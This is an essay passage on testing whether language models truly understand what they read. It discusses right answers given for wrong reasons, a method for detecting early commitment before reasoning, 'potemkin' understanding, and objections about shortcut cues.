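Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model answers "Petrel" and explains that it chose the last boat mentioned, the test writer has found a shortcut. If it cites the annex, it may have made the intended inference, or it may have settled on the answer first and found the reason afterwards.

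Models give right answers for wrong reasons often enough to matter. *Pun Unintended* (2025) found that GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 gave a wrong explanation for at least 20% of the puns they had correctly identified. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) found that models sometimes answered a true-or-false question correctly and then wrote faulty reasoning for it. On one set of such questions, correct answers with faulty reasoning made up about 96% of the flawed responses from Gemma, a small Google model.

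A model can also reason correctly and still give a wrong answer. In Humanity's First Exam, models made 132 errors in carrying out simple text procedures, 111 of them by the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result but then gave a different final answer. Marking only the final answer would miss that the steps were right in those cases.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, look for signs that a model has decided before it reasons. Their method works as follows:

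1. Divide the written reasoning into steps.
2. After each step, cut off the rest and make the model begin its final answer.
3. Measure how far the model's probabilities concentrate on a few possible next words. Strong concentration means that the model has largely committed itself.
4. Combine the measurements into one score, which is high if the model committed early.

The method was tested on mathematics and programming problems with an added shortcut. In one version, the prompt included a claim that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number. A response counted as shortcut reasoning if the model was right with this hint and wrong without it. When models took the shortcut, their confidence tended to be high from the start; otherwise, it grew as the reasoning progressed.

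With the professor's hint, the score ranked a shortcut response above a genuine one 78% to 83% of the time in mathematics and 64% to 71% in programming, where guessing would give 50%. It did better than GPT-4o, which judged the responses by reading the reasoning, though only slightly on programming problems with this hint. Zhang and colleagues used only models with three or four billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

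They may not carry over to reading tests either. A model has the whole passage before it starts writing, so early confidence could mean that it understood an easy passage at once. Early confidence is more suspicious if it remains after the tester removes the necessary evidence. A model that settles on the Petrel just as quickly without sentence 5 isn't using the annex. The method also requires the model's internal probabilities, which a tester may not have for a commercial model.

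A model may also answer without writing out any reasoning. The tester can still change the facts of an item and check the new answer.

### Explaining a concept and applying it

A model that explains an idea correctly may still fail to use it. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it answered correctly that the words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call such cases "potemkins", after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend.

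Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models were then asked to recognise examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. The failure rate was 0.40 for both writing and editing. For recognising examples, it was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means doing no better than guessing. Since these were yes-or-no questions, the models were wrong about 27% of the time.

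Mancoridis and colleagues use this to question exams written for people. An exam can test a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions reveal the mistake. They call a minimal set of questions that exposes every human misunderstanding a *keystone* set. In symbols, let *f\** be the correct interpretation of a concept, *F<sub>h</sub>* the interpretations people might have and *S* the keystone set. Then:

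if *f* is in *F<sub>h</sub>* and *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f\**

The guarantee covers only interpretations in *F<sub>h</sub>*, the set of ways people might interpret a concept. A model that misunderstands the concept in a way no person would may still pass the exam. Mancoridis and colleagues state that the exam is valid for models if they have the same set of possible interpretations as people. It is enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people lack, which is a weaker condition.

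The experiment is less conclusive than the argument. Reciting a definition is a weak test even for people, because a student may have memorised it. When the researchers also required correct answers to some recognition questions, success on further questions improved only modestly, which partly answers this concern. But they only gave examples of mistakes that people who could define the concepts would not make, and did not measure how often such people failed the same tasks. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates may be much lower now.

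A reading test should make the model apply a distinction to new cases. A model may correctly explain that recommending a purchase differs from approving it and still answer "Halcyon". Several short texts in which one person recommends one thing and someone else approves another would test the distinction better than asking the model to explain it. Wrong options based on human mistakes may miss errors that only models make, so a test author should read a sample of models' open-ended answers before writing the options.

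### Objections

A question can be hard without requiring deep reasoning. Across the 19 kinds of task in Humanity's First Exam, those that people found harder tended to be easier for models, with a rank correlation of -0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while models struggled to count objects in pictures. A lower score after a design change may also come from distraction or length. For example, irrelevant passages lowered scores on economics problems whether or not models reasoned at length. Even in WildTrace, the kind of reasoning explained only about 3% of the variation in scores.

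An author can partly address this objection by adding the inference to the passage and checking whether the model then answers correctly. If a model fails the ferry item but succeeds when the passage includes "The vessel in the annex was the Petrel", it had trouble connecting the sentences or finding the second one. If it still fails, something else caused the failure, perhaps the wording of the options. The added sentence must not state the answer itself, because any model would then answer correctly.

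People use shortcuts too. Ray Choudhury and colleagues point out that readers skim to save effort and that superficial cues can mislead even capable students. In Kawabata and Sugawara's test, people answered everything correctly only 52.9% of the time. It would be unreasonable to deny that a model understands a text just because it fails a standard that people also fail.

However, people can often read more carefully when skimming isn't enough, as QuALITY's untimed readers did. A fair comparison gives the model the full text and room to reason. A model that still follows the cue under those conditions lacks an ability that the untimed readers had. A cue that both people and models use as a shortcut spoils the test for both, so people's use of it doesn't justify keeping it.

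The most serious objection is that how a model reaches its answers doesn't matter if they stay correct when the test items are varied. A model might list every project in the ferry passage and rule each one out until only the repairs remain. That method is sound, even though the test's author didn't plan it. Ray Choudhury and colleagues allow for such cases, such as a system that predicts patients' health from drug interactions unknown to doctors. Experts could accept its predictions once they understood how it made them, but not if the predictions depended on the release dates of Marvel films.

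Xiao and colleagues agree that how a model reaches its answers wouldn't matter if they were always right. They argue that it matters in law, education and health care, where ordinary readers often can't tell whether an answer is correct. Readers have some reason to trust unchecked answers if the model reasons soundly, but a model that relies on a surface cue may fail as soon as the cue changes.

The objection is therefore right about many practical uses, but its condition is hard to meet. The author can vary only the features they think of, and the rule of choosing the last ferry still gave correct answers after both a rewording and a change of annex. If a system will summarise one council's minutes, testing it on many varied minutes may be enough, and the author doesn't need to establish the inference claim. If it will read kinds of documents that the test didn't include, its past answers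 are a weaker guide, and evidence about how it reached them is more valuable.
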